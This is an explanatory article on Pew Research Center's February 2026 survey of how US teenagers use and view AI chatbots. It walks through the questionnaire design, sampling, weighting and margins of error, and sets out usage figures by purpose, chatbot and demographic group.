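# Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of US teenagers and AI chatbots

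## What Pew asked, and what it published

From September 25 to October 9, 2025, near the start of the school year, Pew Research Center, a polling and research organization in Washington, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, about artificial intelligence (AI). Of the teenagers, 64% said they use AI chatbots, programs that answer typed or spoken requests in conversation, and about three in ten said they use one every day. More than half (54%) said they had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. Fewer parents, 51%, said their teen uses chatbots. Pew published the results on February 24, 2026, in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026).

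### Who Pew is

Pew Research Center is a nonprofit that runs opinion polls and population studies on subjects from religion to immigration. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder, whose money originally came from an oil fortune. According to Pew Research Center's *Our Funding*, two sons and two daughters of Sun Oil Company founder Joseph N. Pew set up seven trusts between 1948 and 1979, and The Pew Charitable Trusts is the sole beneficiary of those trusts.

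Pew Research Center says on its website that it takes no policy positions and does no work for hire, that its own staff choose what to study, and that no funder influences the work. Accordingly, McClain and colleagues offer no advice to schools, parents or lawmakers. Although this description of the center's independence is Pew's own, outsiders can check its reports against the topline, a document released with them that gives the exact wording of the questions, who was asked each one and the full results.

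Pew took advice on the questionnaire from four outside experts, one of them at Google Research, and two teenage reviewers. Google makes Gemini, one of six chatbots the survey asked about by name. Nothing in the published wording favors Gemini, which is not among the examples in the main question.

### What counts as a chatbot

Today's AI chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are general assistants. A student can use either one to solve an equation, summarize a chapter or plan a birthday party. On Character.ai, the user picks or makes up a persona, such as a cartoon hero or an invented friend, and the chatbot responds in that role. The two types overlap, since a teenager can tell ChatGPT to play a friend and can ask a Character.ai persona about algebra.

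Pew used one question to cover both general-purpose and character chatbots. It asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot," and gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples. The 64% who said yes therefore includes teenagers who occasionally check chemistry homework with ChatGPT and teenagers who talk to a character every evening. The question didn't define "chatbot," so teenagers who use only the AI features inside a search engine or messaging app had to decide whether that counted.

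Other researchers also ask about "AI companions," a loose term for chatbots that people use for personal conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, gives one figure for chatbots and companions combined in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Pew's published questions do not use the word "companion." The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, according to the institute, and Pew's age range also starts at 13.

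### One survey, two reports on AI

Pew published the first chatbot figures on December 9, 2025, eleven weeks before the February report. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) gave the 64% figure, the share of daily users and the names of the chatbots that teenagers use. Pew had never before asked teenagers about chatbots in general. Much of the December report was about YouTube, TikTok and other platforms, and its subtitle mentioned them before chatbots.

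In February, McClain and colleagues repeated the 64% figure and added most of the findings people now cite from the survey: what teenagers use chatbots for, how much of their schoolwork they do with them, how often they think other students cheat, how confident they are with the tools, and what they expect of AI over the next 20 years. They also published the parents' answers about chatbots for the first time.

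Two further publications drew on the same 1,458 pairs. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) compared the teenagers' views on school cellphone bans with those of adults from a separate survey, and found that 41% of the teenagers and 74% of the adults supported a ban during class. *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) followed in April. Pew's fall 2025 figures on teenagers come from the same families in each publication, so the publications cannot be used to confirm one another.

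### The order of the questions

The December and February toplines fit together into a single teen questionnaire. It opened with the internet and social media. Then it moved to AI in general, with a one-sentence explanation that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do," and to AI's future impact. Chatbots came after that. The teenagers met the AI questions in this order:

| Question | Who got it | When Pew published the answers |
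|---|---|---|
| How much they have heard about AI | All 1,458 teens | February 2026 |
| AI's impact on society over 20 years | All | February 2026 |
| The main reason for that view, in their own words | Teens who had answered positive (470) or negative (354) | February 2026 |
| AI's impact on them personally over 20 years | All | February 2026 |
| Whether today's AI would do six kinds of work better or worse than people | All | February 2026 |
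| How much they have heard about AI chatbots | All | February 2026 |
| Whether they ever use one | 1,380 who had heard of chatbots | December 2025, again in February 2026 |
| How often they use one | 894 chatbot users | December 2025 |
| How confident they are in using them | 894 chatbot users | February 2026 |
| Which of six chatbots they use | 894 chatbot users | December 2025 |
| Which of eight purposes they have used them for | 894 chatbot users | February 2026 |
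| How much schoolwork, how helpful, which tasks | 766 who had used them for schoolwork | February 2026 |
| How often students at their school cheat with them | 1,256 who had heard of chatbots and were not homeschooled | February 2026 |

The question on which chatbots they use stands where it fits best; neither topline settles its exact place.

The order of survey questions can affect the answers, because people may still have one question in mind when they answer the next. Pew asked the teenagers for their forecasts for society before asking about their own chatbot habits. This is an advantage for the forecasts, because nobody had just been through a list of useful things that chatbots had done for them. But it may have affected the later answers. A girl who had just typed that AI makes people lazy might be a little more reluctant to admit that she does most of her homework with it. Pew shuffled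 the items within lists and reversed the answer options for some teenagers, but the toplines show no version in which the chatbot questions came first, so there is no way to tell whether this happened or to measure the effect.

Parents answered a separate questionnaire. Pew asked them how much they had heard about chatbots, whether their teen uses one, which uses they would accept and whether they ever talk with their teen about chatbots. Parents seem to have answered these questions before the ones on social media, the reverse of the teenagers' order. The February topline shows nothing before the parents' chatbot questions, while the April topline from Pew Research Center (2026) has a note before the social media questions indicating that something else came earlier.

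That note, "additional questions held," appears many times in the toplines. It marks places where Pew asked something but left it out of that document. Often Pew published the question at another time. The question on how often teenagers use chatbots is missing from the February topline because Faverio and Sidoti had already published it in December, and the questions on Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok followed in April. Other questions are still missing. For example, the toplines from December to April all omit a question that came just before the one on cheating. It may only have asked what kind of school the teenager attends, since Pew needed that answer to exclude homeschooled teenagers. But with such gaps, nobody outside Pew can be sure what teenagers had read just before certain questions.

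### What a percentage is a share of

As the questionnaire went on, Pew put its questions to smaller and smaller groups, so the main thing to watch when reading the results is which group each percentage is a share of. Pollsters call this group the base, and the same answers give different percentages on different bases.

Take emotional support. Pew put that question only to the 894 teenagers who had said they use chatbots, and 18% of them said they had gotten emotional support or advice from one. The other teenagers, 36% of the total, either do not use chatbots or have never heard of them. Pew did not ask them, but they belong in any count of teenagers as a whole, on the side of those who have not done this. So the 18% shrinks: 18% of 64% is 11.5%, which Pew gives as 12%. (Dividing the raw head counts gives slightly different results, because Pew counts some answers more heavily than others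 to match the population.)

Both figures are correct, but they describe different groups. Emotional support is something 18% of teenagers who use chatbots have sought from them, compared with 12% of all teenagers, or about three students in a class of 25. Writing that 12% of teen chatbot users have done so would understate the share by a third. The topline gives results for both groups, and McClain and colleagues mostly use all teenagers as the base in their text and charts.

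### How the news presented the results

In December, some articles led with social media and others with the chatbot figures. *Survey* (2025), a December 10 article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, opened with daily use of YouTube and TikTok. iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025) reported both the 64% and the exact daily figure, 28%, on the day of release.

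Eleven weeks later, news outlets reported the 64% figure again as new. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* attributed it to a survey "released Tuesday," meaning February 24, and led with the gap between teenagers and parents. Courthouse News listed it, along with daily use, among the findings of Tuesday's report. In eWeek, Jungco's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (2026) credited a "new" survey with the finding that nearly two-thirds of teenagers have used chatbots. The figure was correct, and Pew had not hidden its age, since McClain and colleagues refer to the December report in their introduction. But a reader who remembered 64% from December could easily think a second survey had found the same result, and conclude that use had stopped growing over the winter. Pew surveyed the teenagers only once, in the fall, so its data cannot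 show whether use changed after that.

Some coverage handled this better. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) opened with the 54% who use chatbots for schoolwork, a figure that was new in February, and said that Pew's previous study had asked specifically about ChatGPT. CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, a post from the California School Boards Association, treated majority use as already established. But it misreported 48% as the share "of those who used chatbots" who have had help researching a topic. That is the share of all teenagers, and the share among chatbot users is about three in four.

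Some news stories reversed Pew's finding about parents. CBS News wrote that just 4 in 10 parents talk with their teens about AI use, and the same claim appears in a story in The Hill, excerpted in *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots*, a post on a psychiatry foundation's website. In Pew's survey, 54% of parents said they talk with their teen about chatbots, and 42% said they do not. McClain and colleagues had headed their chart with the smaller group, the "about 4 in 10" who have never had the conversation, and the word "never" seems to have been lost in the news coverage.

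## How 1,458 pairs stand for all US teenagers

Pew reached teenagers through their parents. Ipsos, the market research company that ran the survey for Pew, maintains KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who take surveys online. The panel has about 60,000 members in some 52,000 households (Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*). Ipsos drew a random sample of the members who had told it they had a child between 13 and 17.

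### From a postal address to a finished pair

KnowledgePanel is a probability panel, so Ipsos chooses whom to invite at random, drawing addresses from the Postal Service's delivery list. McClain and colleagues note that estimates of how much of the population the list covers range from the low 90s to 98%. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025) says that the company recruits people by putting a dollar in the letter, writing in Spanish as well as English, telephoning some of the households that don't reply, and drawing extra addresses for the kinds of households that seldom join or soon leave. Households without internet access get a free tablet and a data plan, because a panel of people who were already online would miss the families that probably use chatbots least.

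The selected parents got an email on September 25, 2025. The table shows how many remained at each stage after that. Some of the totals were calculated by subtracting the losses that McClain and colleagues list.

| Stage | Number left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who got the invitation | 3,516 | |
| Parents who responded | 2,331 | 1,185 |
| Parents who confirmed that they had a child aged 13 to 17 | 2,067 | 264 |
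| Parents who let Ipsos contact the teen | 1,618 | 449 |
| Teens who started the questionnaire | 1,506 | 112 |
| Teens who finished it | 1,461 | 45 |
| Pairs that Pew kept | 1,458 | 3 |

The last three pairs had skipped a third or more of the questions. If a family had several teenagers in the age range, one was selected at random. Nine in ten teenagers whose parents agreed completed the survey. Most of the eligible families that dropped out did so one step earlier, before the parent had agreed.

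### The parents who said no

Of the 2,067 eligible households, 606 dropped out. In 449 of those, or 22% of all eligible households, the parent did not let Ipsos contact the teen. The effect on the results depends on how these teenagers differ from the ones who took part.

The bias could go in either direction. A parent who keeps a teenager out of a survey may also watch the teenager's phone closely. In that case, the missing teenagers use chatbots less, and Pew's 64% is too high. But a parent may refuse because the teenager is going through a bad time, and then the survey misses some of the teenagers most likely to have asked a chatbot for comfort.

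Health researchers know a similar problem from school surveys on drinking and drugs. Far fewer students take part when a parent has to agree first ("active" consent), as in Pew's survey, than when students are included unless a parent objects ("passive" consent). In *Parental Consent Procedures*, a study that recruited ninth graders for an alcohol program, the response rate was 91.8% with passive consent and 30.4% with active consent, and students in the active group reported less drinking. A meta-analysis, *The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors* (2017), also found less self-reported substance use in studies with active consent. According to research reviewed in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, active consent tends to leave out boys, older teenagers, ethnic minorities and students with low grades, among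 others. Pew can correct for a shortage of boys, older teenagers or minorities because it knows how many there are in the population, but it did not correct for grades, which could matter for the questions on schoolwork.

The resulting bias may still be small. *The Impact of a Written Parental Consent Policy On Estimates* compared the answers of about 2,800 high school students with the answers of only those whose parents had consented in writing, and found "some small biases." Pew also lost a smaller share of families at this step than school studies that require active consent usually do. But many school consent forms presumably never reach a parent, whereas Pew's 449 parents had already opened the survey and stopped at this request. They may therefore be more unusual than the families missing from school studies.

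A rough calculation, ignoring weights, suggests how much the 449 teenagers could have changed the results. They would have made up 24% of a sample that included them. If only 44% of them use chatbots, 20 points fewer than among the teenagers who took part, the overall figure would be about 59% instead of 64%. If they had turned to chatbots for emotional support twice as often as the others, the 12% would become about 15%. Both differences are hypothetical and fairly large. Pew may be able to do better than guess, because eligible parents answered questions about their teen as well as the request for permission, and some parents of the 449 may have said whether their teen uses chatbots. McClain and colleagues report no such comparison.

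### A response rate of 1.2%

Pew gives two response rates, 45% and 1.2%. The higher one covers this survey alone: 1,458 finished pairs out of 3,252 households, which is everyone Ipsos invited except the 264 who turned out to have no child in the age range. The lower one also counts the people who never joined the panel or had since left it. On average, 8% of the households that Ipsos tried to recruit had joined, and 33% of those who joined were still active when the survey began. Multiplying the three stages gives the cumulative rate:

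0.08 × 0.33 × 0.45 = 0.012, or 1.2%

Out of 1,000 households that Ipsos approaches, about 80 join, 26 stay active and 12 complete a survey like this one. Most of the loss came before Pew's survey existed, so it cannot have been a reaction to the subject of AI. Recruiting has probably not become easier. In 2025 Ipsos drew 635,000 households for recruitment and added 20,354 new members with completed profiles, or about three per 100 households, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

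A rate this low looks disastrous, but it does not in itself make the results wrong. The damage depends on whether the people who respond differ from the rest in whatever the survey measures. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, start from a standard formula for this error in a simple random sample:

error = (covariance of the trait and the chance of responding) ÷ (average chance of responding)

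The covariance measures how closely chatbot use and responding to the survey are related. If families with and without a chatbot user are equally likely to respond, it is zero, and even a tiny response rate doesn't bias the result. But if they differ slightly, dividing the covariance by a very small average response rate produces a noticeable error. For example, if 60% of teenagers use chatbots, and their families complete all the stages 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for other families, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.00048. Dividing by the average response rate, 0.0122, gives an error of 3.9 percentage points, so the survey would report 64%. With response rates around 60%, the same 0.2-point difference would shift the result by less than a tenth of a point.

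Researchers disagree about how often low response rates bias survey results in practice. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, combined 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias. Their work and an earlier review suggested that a survey's response rate was a poor guide to this bias, but a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers concluded that higher response rates do go with less of it.

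Jabkowski and colleagues then checked 776 European surveys for bias by looking at the share of women among married people living in two-person households. That share must be almost exactly half, so a large departure from half shows that one sex was more likely to respond. Between 1999 and 2018 response rates fell by 7 or 8 points a decade, but this measure of bias did not grow. The result is only partly reassuring for Pew, because the typical survey in the study had a response rate of around half, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their finding holds when rates are very low. They also tested only for bias in sex, which Pew's weighting corrects for anyway.

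A poll's accuracy depends more on its topic. Pew Research Center (2017) checked its own telephone polls against government surveys and found an average difference of 2.7 points in 2016, almost the same as in 2012. But the polls overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organization by about 16 points, and voter registration by about 7. It seems that people who join groups are also more likely to answer polls. Pew found no substantial bias on party or religion.

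Weighting does not necessarily correct for differences between people who answer a survey and people who don't. The American Time Use Survey draws its sample from people who have already answered a larger government survey, so researchers can look up how much volunteering its nonrespondents reported earlier. *How Social Processes Distort Measurement* found that people who answered the second survey had reported much more volunteering in the first than those who didn't, even within demographic groups. If volunteers of every age and race are more willing to respond, counting one age group more heavily than another cannot remove the excess of volunteers.

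*Who's Left Out?* (Barlas and Thomas, 2021), a study by Ipsos staff, offers a hint about whether chatbot use is more like volunteering or more like religion. Ipsos sent a paper questionnaire, under a different brand name, to 997 households that had just joined KnowledgePanel and 3,300 that had not. The two groups were similar in age, race, income and much else, but 23% of those who had not joined used the internet for an hour a week or less, compared with 12% of those who had. Only about a quarter of the households that had turned down the panel answered this questionnaire, so the most reluctant people are missing from the comparison.

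Pew does not weight by internet use. If parents on the panel are more comfortable online than other parents, and their teenagers are too, the 64% figure is probably a little high. The effect may be small, since many adults who are rarely online are likely to be older than the parents of teenagers.

### Random panels and volunteers

Even with so few people responding, the random draw in a probability panel means that Ipsos knows each address's chance of selection, though nobody knows how likely a given person is to join after that. The usual alternative is an opt-in sample, in which people volunteer through online ads or websites that offer rewards for taking surveys.

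Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a test of both kinds of sample. In the summer of 2021, Pew asked about 5,000 adults from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources the same questions, weighted all six samples the same way, and compared the answers with 28 official figures. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

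The difference was larger among 18- to 29-year-olds, for whom the average error was 3.6 points in the panels and 11.2 in the opt-in samples, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. Much of the difference seems to come from people who click "yes" to nearly everything, perhaps to avoid being screened out and losing the reward. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with about 1% in the panels. These respondents distort figures for uncommon behavior the most. If 8% of a sample always said yes, something that 12% of the honest respondents had done would be reported as 19%. Pew's questions about what teenagers use chatbots for are also yes-or-no questions.

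Pew and Ipsos both have a stake in this comparison, because one of the panels in the test was Pew's own and Ipsos sells access to KnowledgePanel. But a 2011 academic study that compared seven opt-in samples with two random ones got a similar result. However, all three panels in Pew's test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point.

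Coopersmith and colleagues found in 2025 that KnowledgePanel's estimates differed from official figures on subjects such as housing, health and volunteering by an average of about 2.2 points. All these tests were on adults. There is no official count of teenage chatbot users to compare with Pew's 64%.

### Why some answers count more than others

Pew included more Black and Hispanic families than a random draw would have produced so that it would have enough to report each group separately. Ipsos invited extra Black and Hispanic parents, offered Black panelists $40 instead of the usual $10, and sent an extra reminder to Hispanic parents who had not responded. The final sample included 279 Black and 492 Hispanic teenagers, together more than half of the total.

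If every answer counted equally, these groups would pull the national figures too far toward their own. Weighting prevents this by making some answers count for less than one person and others for more. Pew starts with each parent's chance of having been recruited and then selected for this survey; the lower the chance, the higher the weight. Next it compares the sample with census figures for parents of teenagers. The traits it uses are:

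- age and gender in combination
- race and ethnicity
- region, and whether the family lives in a metropolitan area
- parents' education
- household income, both alone and in combination with race and ethnicity
- household size
- language proficiency

Adjusting the weights to fit one trait can worsen the fit on another, so the computer adjusts for each trait repeatedly until the sample matches on all of them. Pollsters call this raking.

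Pew weights parents and teenagers separately because they represent different populations. Two-thirds of the parents surveyed were women, so fathers' answers have to count for more in the parent results. The teen weight starts from the parent weight and adjusts for Pew questioning only one teenager per household. A boy with a sister in the age range was half as likely to be chosen as an only child in a similar family, so his answers need to count about twice as much. Finally, Pew rakes the teen weights on the same traits as the parent weights, except education, to match teenagers who live with their parents.

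### The margin of error by hand

Pew gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.3 percentage points for teenagers as a whole. It describes how far chance in drawing the sample is likely to move a result: in about 95 of 100 samples drawn the same way, the result would land within the margin of what a survey of the whole population would find. For a simple random sample, in which everyone counts equally, the formula is

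margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin. With 1,458 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,458) = 0.026, or 2.6 points.

Pew's margin is wider because of the weighting. When some answers count for much more than others, the result depends heavily on fewer people, so chance affects it more. Solving the formula for n with a margin of 3.3 points gives 0.9604 ÷ 0.033² ≈ 880, so the 1,458 teenagers are about as informative as a simple random sample of 880. This loss of precision comes from the oversamples and from correcting for uneven response. It is a reasonable trade-off, since the oversamples allow separate results for Black and Hispanic teenagers.

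The margin of error is smaller for results far from 50%. It is about 2 points for the 12% of teenagers who have sought emotional support or advice from chatbots, giving a range of roughly 10% to 14%.

Smaller groups have wider margins, and here the national figure of 3.3 points no longer applies:

| Teenagers | Number | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | 764 | 4.5 |
| Girls | 673 | 4.8 |
| White | 536 | 4.9 |
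| Black | 279 | 7.8 |
| Hispanic | 492 | 6.1 |
| Household income under $30,000 | 300 | 7.9 |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 431 | 5.9 |
| $75,000 and over | 727 | 4.2 |

### Is a gap between two groups real?

The difference between two groups' results has its own margin of error, which is larger than either group's because chance can push one result up and the other down. It equals the square root of the sum of the squares of the two groups' margins.

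Faverio and Sidoti reported that 66% of teenagers in households with incomes of $75,000 or more use chatbots, compared with 56% in households under $30,000. This 10-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, √(4.2² + 7.9²) ≈ 8.9 points, so it is statistically significant at the 95% level. In households with incomes from $30,000 to $74,999, 60% of teenagers use chatbots. That is 6 points below the top group, which is within the margin of √(4.2² + 5.9²) ≈ 7.2 points, so chance alone could easily have produced the gap. Faverio and Sidoti reach the same conclusion, and add that the middle group does not differ significantly from the lowest one either.

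Two groups' ranges can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, can mislead them. Here the top group's range runs from about 62% to 70% and the lowest group's from 48% to 64%, yet the difference is statistically significant. It is unlikely that the top group's figure is too high and the lowest group's too low by enough to create the whole gap.

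When two groups don't really differ, a comparison between them will still pass the test about one time in 20. Pew compares teenagers by race, income and gender on dozens of answers, so a few of the gaps it reports may well be due to chance, most likely the ones that only just pass.

### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error covers only chance in drawing the sample. It doesn't account for misread questions, refusals, or the offline families missing from the sample.

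Pew's results represent only teenagers who live with their parents, which excludes, for example, young people in group homes or juvenile detention. Pew offered the questionnaire in English and Spanish, so families who read neither language are also missing. Asian teenagers took part and count toward the national figures, but there were too few of them for Pew to report their answers separately.

Question wording is another source of error that no formula measures. Pew asked teenagers whether they "ever" use a chatbot. Among those who had tried one only once, some may have said yes and others no.

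The teenagers filled in the questionnaire themselves, online, which should have made it easier to be frank. Ipsos cites growing agreement among researchers that people distort their answers less when there is no interviewer. But a parent had just answered a questionnaire on the same subject and given permission for this one, and Pew does not report whether parents stayed nearby or looked at the screen.

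Teenagers hold back when they expect their parents to find out. *Observational research with adolescents*, a paper on parental permission, cites a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which only 1% would report suicidal thoughts if researchers were going to share the information with their parents. Suicidal thoughts are far more serious to admit than chatbot use, and Pew didn't tell teenagers it would share their answers with their parents. Still, a teenager answering with a parent beside her might well leave out that she asks ChatGPT for advice about her family, or that it does most of her homework. Such omissions would make Pew's figures for emotional support and for heavy use in schoolwork too low.

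## How many teens use chatbots, how often and for what

Pew used two questions to estimate that 64% of US teenagers use AI chatbots. It first asked all 1,458 teenagers in the survey how much they had heard about chatbots. According to McClain and colleagues, 56% had heard a lot and 39% a little. Pew then asked these 1,380 teenagers, 95% of the sample, whether they ever use one, and 67% said yes, which is about 64% of the whole sample. Another 31% of the sample had heard of chatbots but said they don't use them, and the 5% who had heard nothing were not asked the second question.

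Even at the low end of the margin of error, a clear majority of US teens use chatbots. The wording of the question is a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error.

### What "ever use" covers

The question's wording, "Do you ever use", is in the present tense but sets no time limit or minimum amount of use. A teen who tried ChatGPT once in seventh grade and never used it again should strictly say no, but the word "ever" may lead them to say yes. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* also counts past use, reporting that 64% of teens "have used" a chatbot.

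Other researchers have stated more clearly what counts as use. In *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs (2025) asked 303 Belgian adolescents in 2023 whether they had already sent something to My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. A single message counted, and about 70% said yes, months after Snapchat had opened My AI to all its users. In *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026) reported that 73.5% of 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 used generative AI (AI that produces text, pictures or other content) at least once or twice a year.

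AI summaries in search results are also hard to classify. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who encountered one on Google in March 2025 were less likely to click through to other websites. A teenager who reads only the summary has gotten an answer from AI without opening a chatbot. If that is her only use of AI, she should probably answer no when Pew asks whether she uses chatbots, since all three of Pew's examples are programs that hold a conversation. The share of teenagers who get information from AI in any form is therefore likely higher than 64%.

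Some teenagers may not count an assistant built into a social app as a chatbot. Snapchat, which 55% of US teenagers use according to Faverio and Sidoti, has a chatbot called My AI. A teenager who occasionally asks it something while messaging friends may not connect it with ChatGPT or Copilot. If she said she didn't use chatbots, nothing later in the survey would have corrected her answer. Pew's list of specific chatbots might have reminded some teenagers that they use Meta AI in Instagram or WhatsApp, but Pew showed the list only to those who had already said they used chatbots, and it didn't include My AI.

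The 64% could overstate how many teens use chatbots if those who tried one only once said yes, and could understate it if others overlooked a built-in assistant. We can't tell from Pew's data which error is larger, but the answers on how often teens use chatbots limit how large the first could be.

### How often they use them

Faverio and Sidoti report that 4% of all teenagers use chatbots almost constantly, 12% several times a day and 12% about once a day, so 28% use one daily. Another 18% use them several times a week, so 46% use them at least that often. The remaining users, 18% of all teenagers, use them less often. This last group presumably includes anyone who had tried a chatbot only once but still said they use chatbots.

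Among the 894 teens who use chatbots, 44% use one daily, which works out to 28% of all teens. The share of users who chose "less often," the lowest option, is also 28%.

Pew asked about social media with the same "do you ever use" wording and frequency options, so the chatbot and social media figures are directly comparable. The last column adds up the answers from each service's users that indicate daily use.

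| Service | All teens who ever use it | All teens who use it daily | Users who use it daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 92% | 76% | 82% |
| TikTok | 68% | 61% | 92% |
| AI chatbots | 64% | 28% | 44% |
| Instagram | 63% | 55% | 87% |
| Snapchat | 55% | 46% | 86% |
| Facebook | 31% | 20% | 62% |

Chatbots have about as many teenage users as Instagram but only half as many daily users. Fewer than a third of teenagers use Facebook, but a larger share of its users visit every day than of chatbot users. The gap is wider for the heaviest use, with 21% of teenagers saying they are on TikTok almost constantly, compared with 4% for chatbots. These figures don't measure how much the use matters, since five minutes with a chatbot can produce an entire essay while an hour of videos may have no lasting effect.

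Teenagers may also misjudge how often they use chatbots. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by analyzing what 3,363 young people typed into chatbot apps on their phones and tablets between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app whose maker took part in the research. Everyone in the study had used at least one chatbot app, but the median user had done so on only 4 days in nine months and sent six messages to an app on a typical day of use.

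This looks very different from Pew's finding that 44% of chatbot users use one daily, but the records have large gaps. They leave out chatbots opened in a web browser, those inside Snapchat and Meta's apps, and spoken conversations. The young people could also turn off the Aura keyboard, which would make a day of heavy use look like a day of none. About a quarter of them were under 13. The study is better evidence that use varies widely, since some young people used chatbots on a single day and others on more than 200.

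### Which chatbots they use

ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot, and 59% of all teenagers use it. Gemini is second at 23%, followed by Meta AI (20%), Copilot (14%), Character.ai (9%) and Anthropic's Claude (3%). Among teenagers who use chatbots, 92% use ChatGPT, so most of Pew's findings about "chatbot users" describe ChatGPT users, who may also use other chatbots.

Teens who use chatbots use about two of the six products on average, since the six shares among users add up to about 200%. The true average may be higher, because Pew asked about only those six and Maheux and colleagues found young people typing into 88 apps. A teenager whose only chatbot is My AI or a little-known role-play app is counted in the 64% who use chatbots but not in the share for any of the six products.

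### What they use them for

Pew then gave the users a list of eight purposes and asked whether they had "ever used" chatbots for each.

| Purpose | All teens | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 57% | 89% |
| Get help with schoolwork | 54% | 85% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 74% |
| Summarize an article, book or video | 42% | 65% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 38% | 59% |
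| Get news | 19% | 30% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 25% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 12% | 18% |

Most users have tried several of these purposes. The percentages in the right-hand column add up to 445%, so the average user has tried between four and five. But the purposes overlap. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis before a biology test could say yes to both searching for information and getting help with schoolwork.

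"Have you ever used" includes a single occasion, so the table doesn't show how much teenagers use chatbots for each purpose or which purposes take up the most time. Someone who once asked for a picture gives the same answer as someone who makes images every night. Schoolwork is the only purpose for which Pew also published an amount. One in ten teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

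The Aura records show both whether young people had ever used a chatbot for a given purpose and how often they did so. Maheux and colleagues found that 15% had used one at least once to prepare for a real social situation, such as telling a parent about a bad grade, but this came up on only 3% of the days of use (the researchers counted each app separately, so a day with two apps counts twice). Far more of them, 83%, had used a chatbot at least once as a tool to solve a problem or answer a question, and this came up on 62% of the days.

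Pew's list of eight purposes also has no entry for role-play, in which the user and the chatbot act out a story together. A boy who spends his evenings in a fantasy adventure on Character.ai might have chosen "fun," "casual conversation" or both, so the survey can't distinguish role-play from uses such as asking for a joke. In the Aura records, sexual role-play came up on 15% of the days, and more often among younger users than among 16- and 17-year-olds. Young people also typed more on those days than on days when they used a chatbot as a tool.

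### Differences by age, race and income

Boys and girls use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 63% and 64%. Other groups differ more in whether they use chatbots and which ones they choose. Percentages in this table are shares of all teenagers in each group.

| Teenagers | Any chatbot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta AI | Character.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 13 to 14 | 57% | 51% | 20% | 17% | 7% |
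| Ages 15 to 17 | 68% | 64% | 24% | 22% | 10% |
| White | 58% | 55% | 17% | 15% | 6% |
| Black | 69% | 65% | 32% | 32% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 59% | 26% | 23% | 10% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 56% | 48% | 19% | 23% | 15% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 60% | 53% | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| $75,000 and over | 66% | 62% | 23% | 18% | 7% |

The 11-point age gap is well outside its margin of error, and a gap also appears in data that doesn't rely on teenagers' own accounts. A separate analysis of Aura data, summarized in Scimex's *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots*, found chatbot apps in use on the phones of 50.4% of 15- to 17-year-olds and 42% of 13- and 14-year-olds. Among younger children, a Youth AI Safety Institute survey published in October 2026 found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion.

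Black and Hispanic teenagers are more likely than White teenagers to use chatbots, and those who do are also more likely to use them daily. Faverio and Sidoti report that 35% of Black, 33% of Hispanic and 22% of White teenagers use chatbots daily. Dividing these figures by the share of each group that uses chatbots at all shows that about half of Black and Hispanic users are daily users, compared with 38% of White users. The same calculation by age gives 46% for older users and 42% for younger ones, so most of the age gap in daily use comes from younger teenagers being less likely to use chatbots at all.

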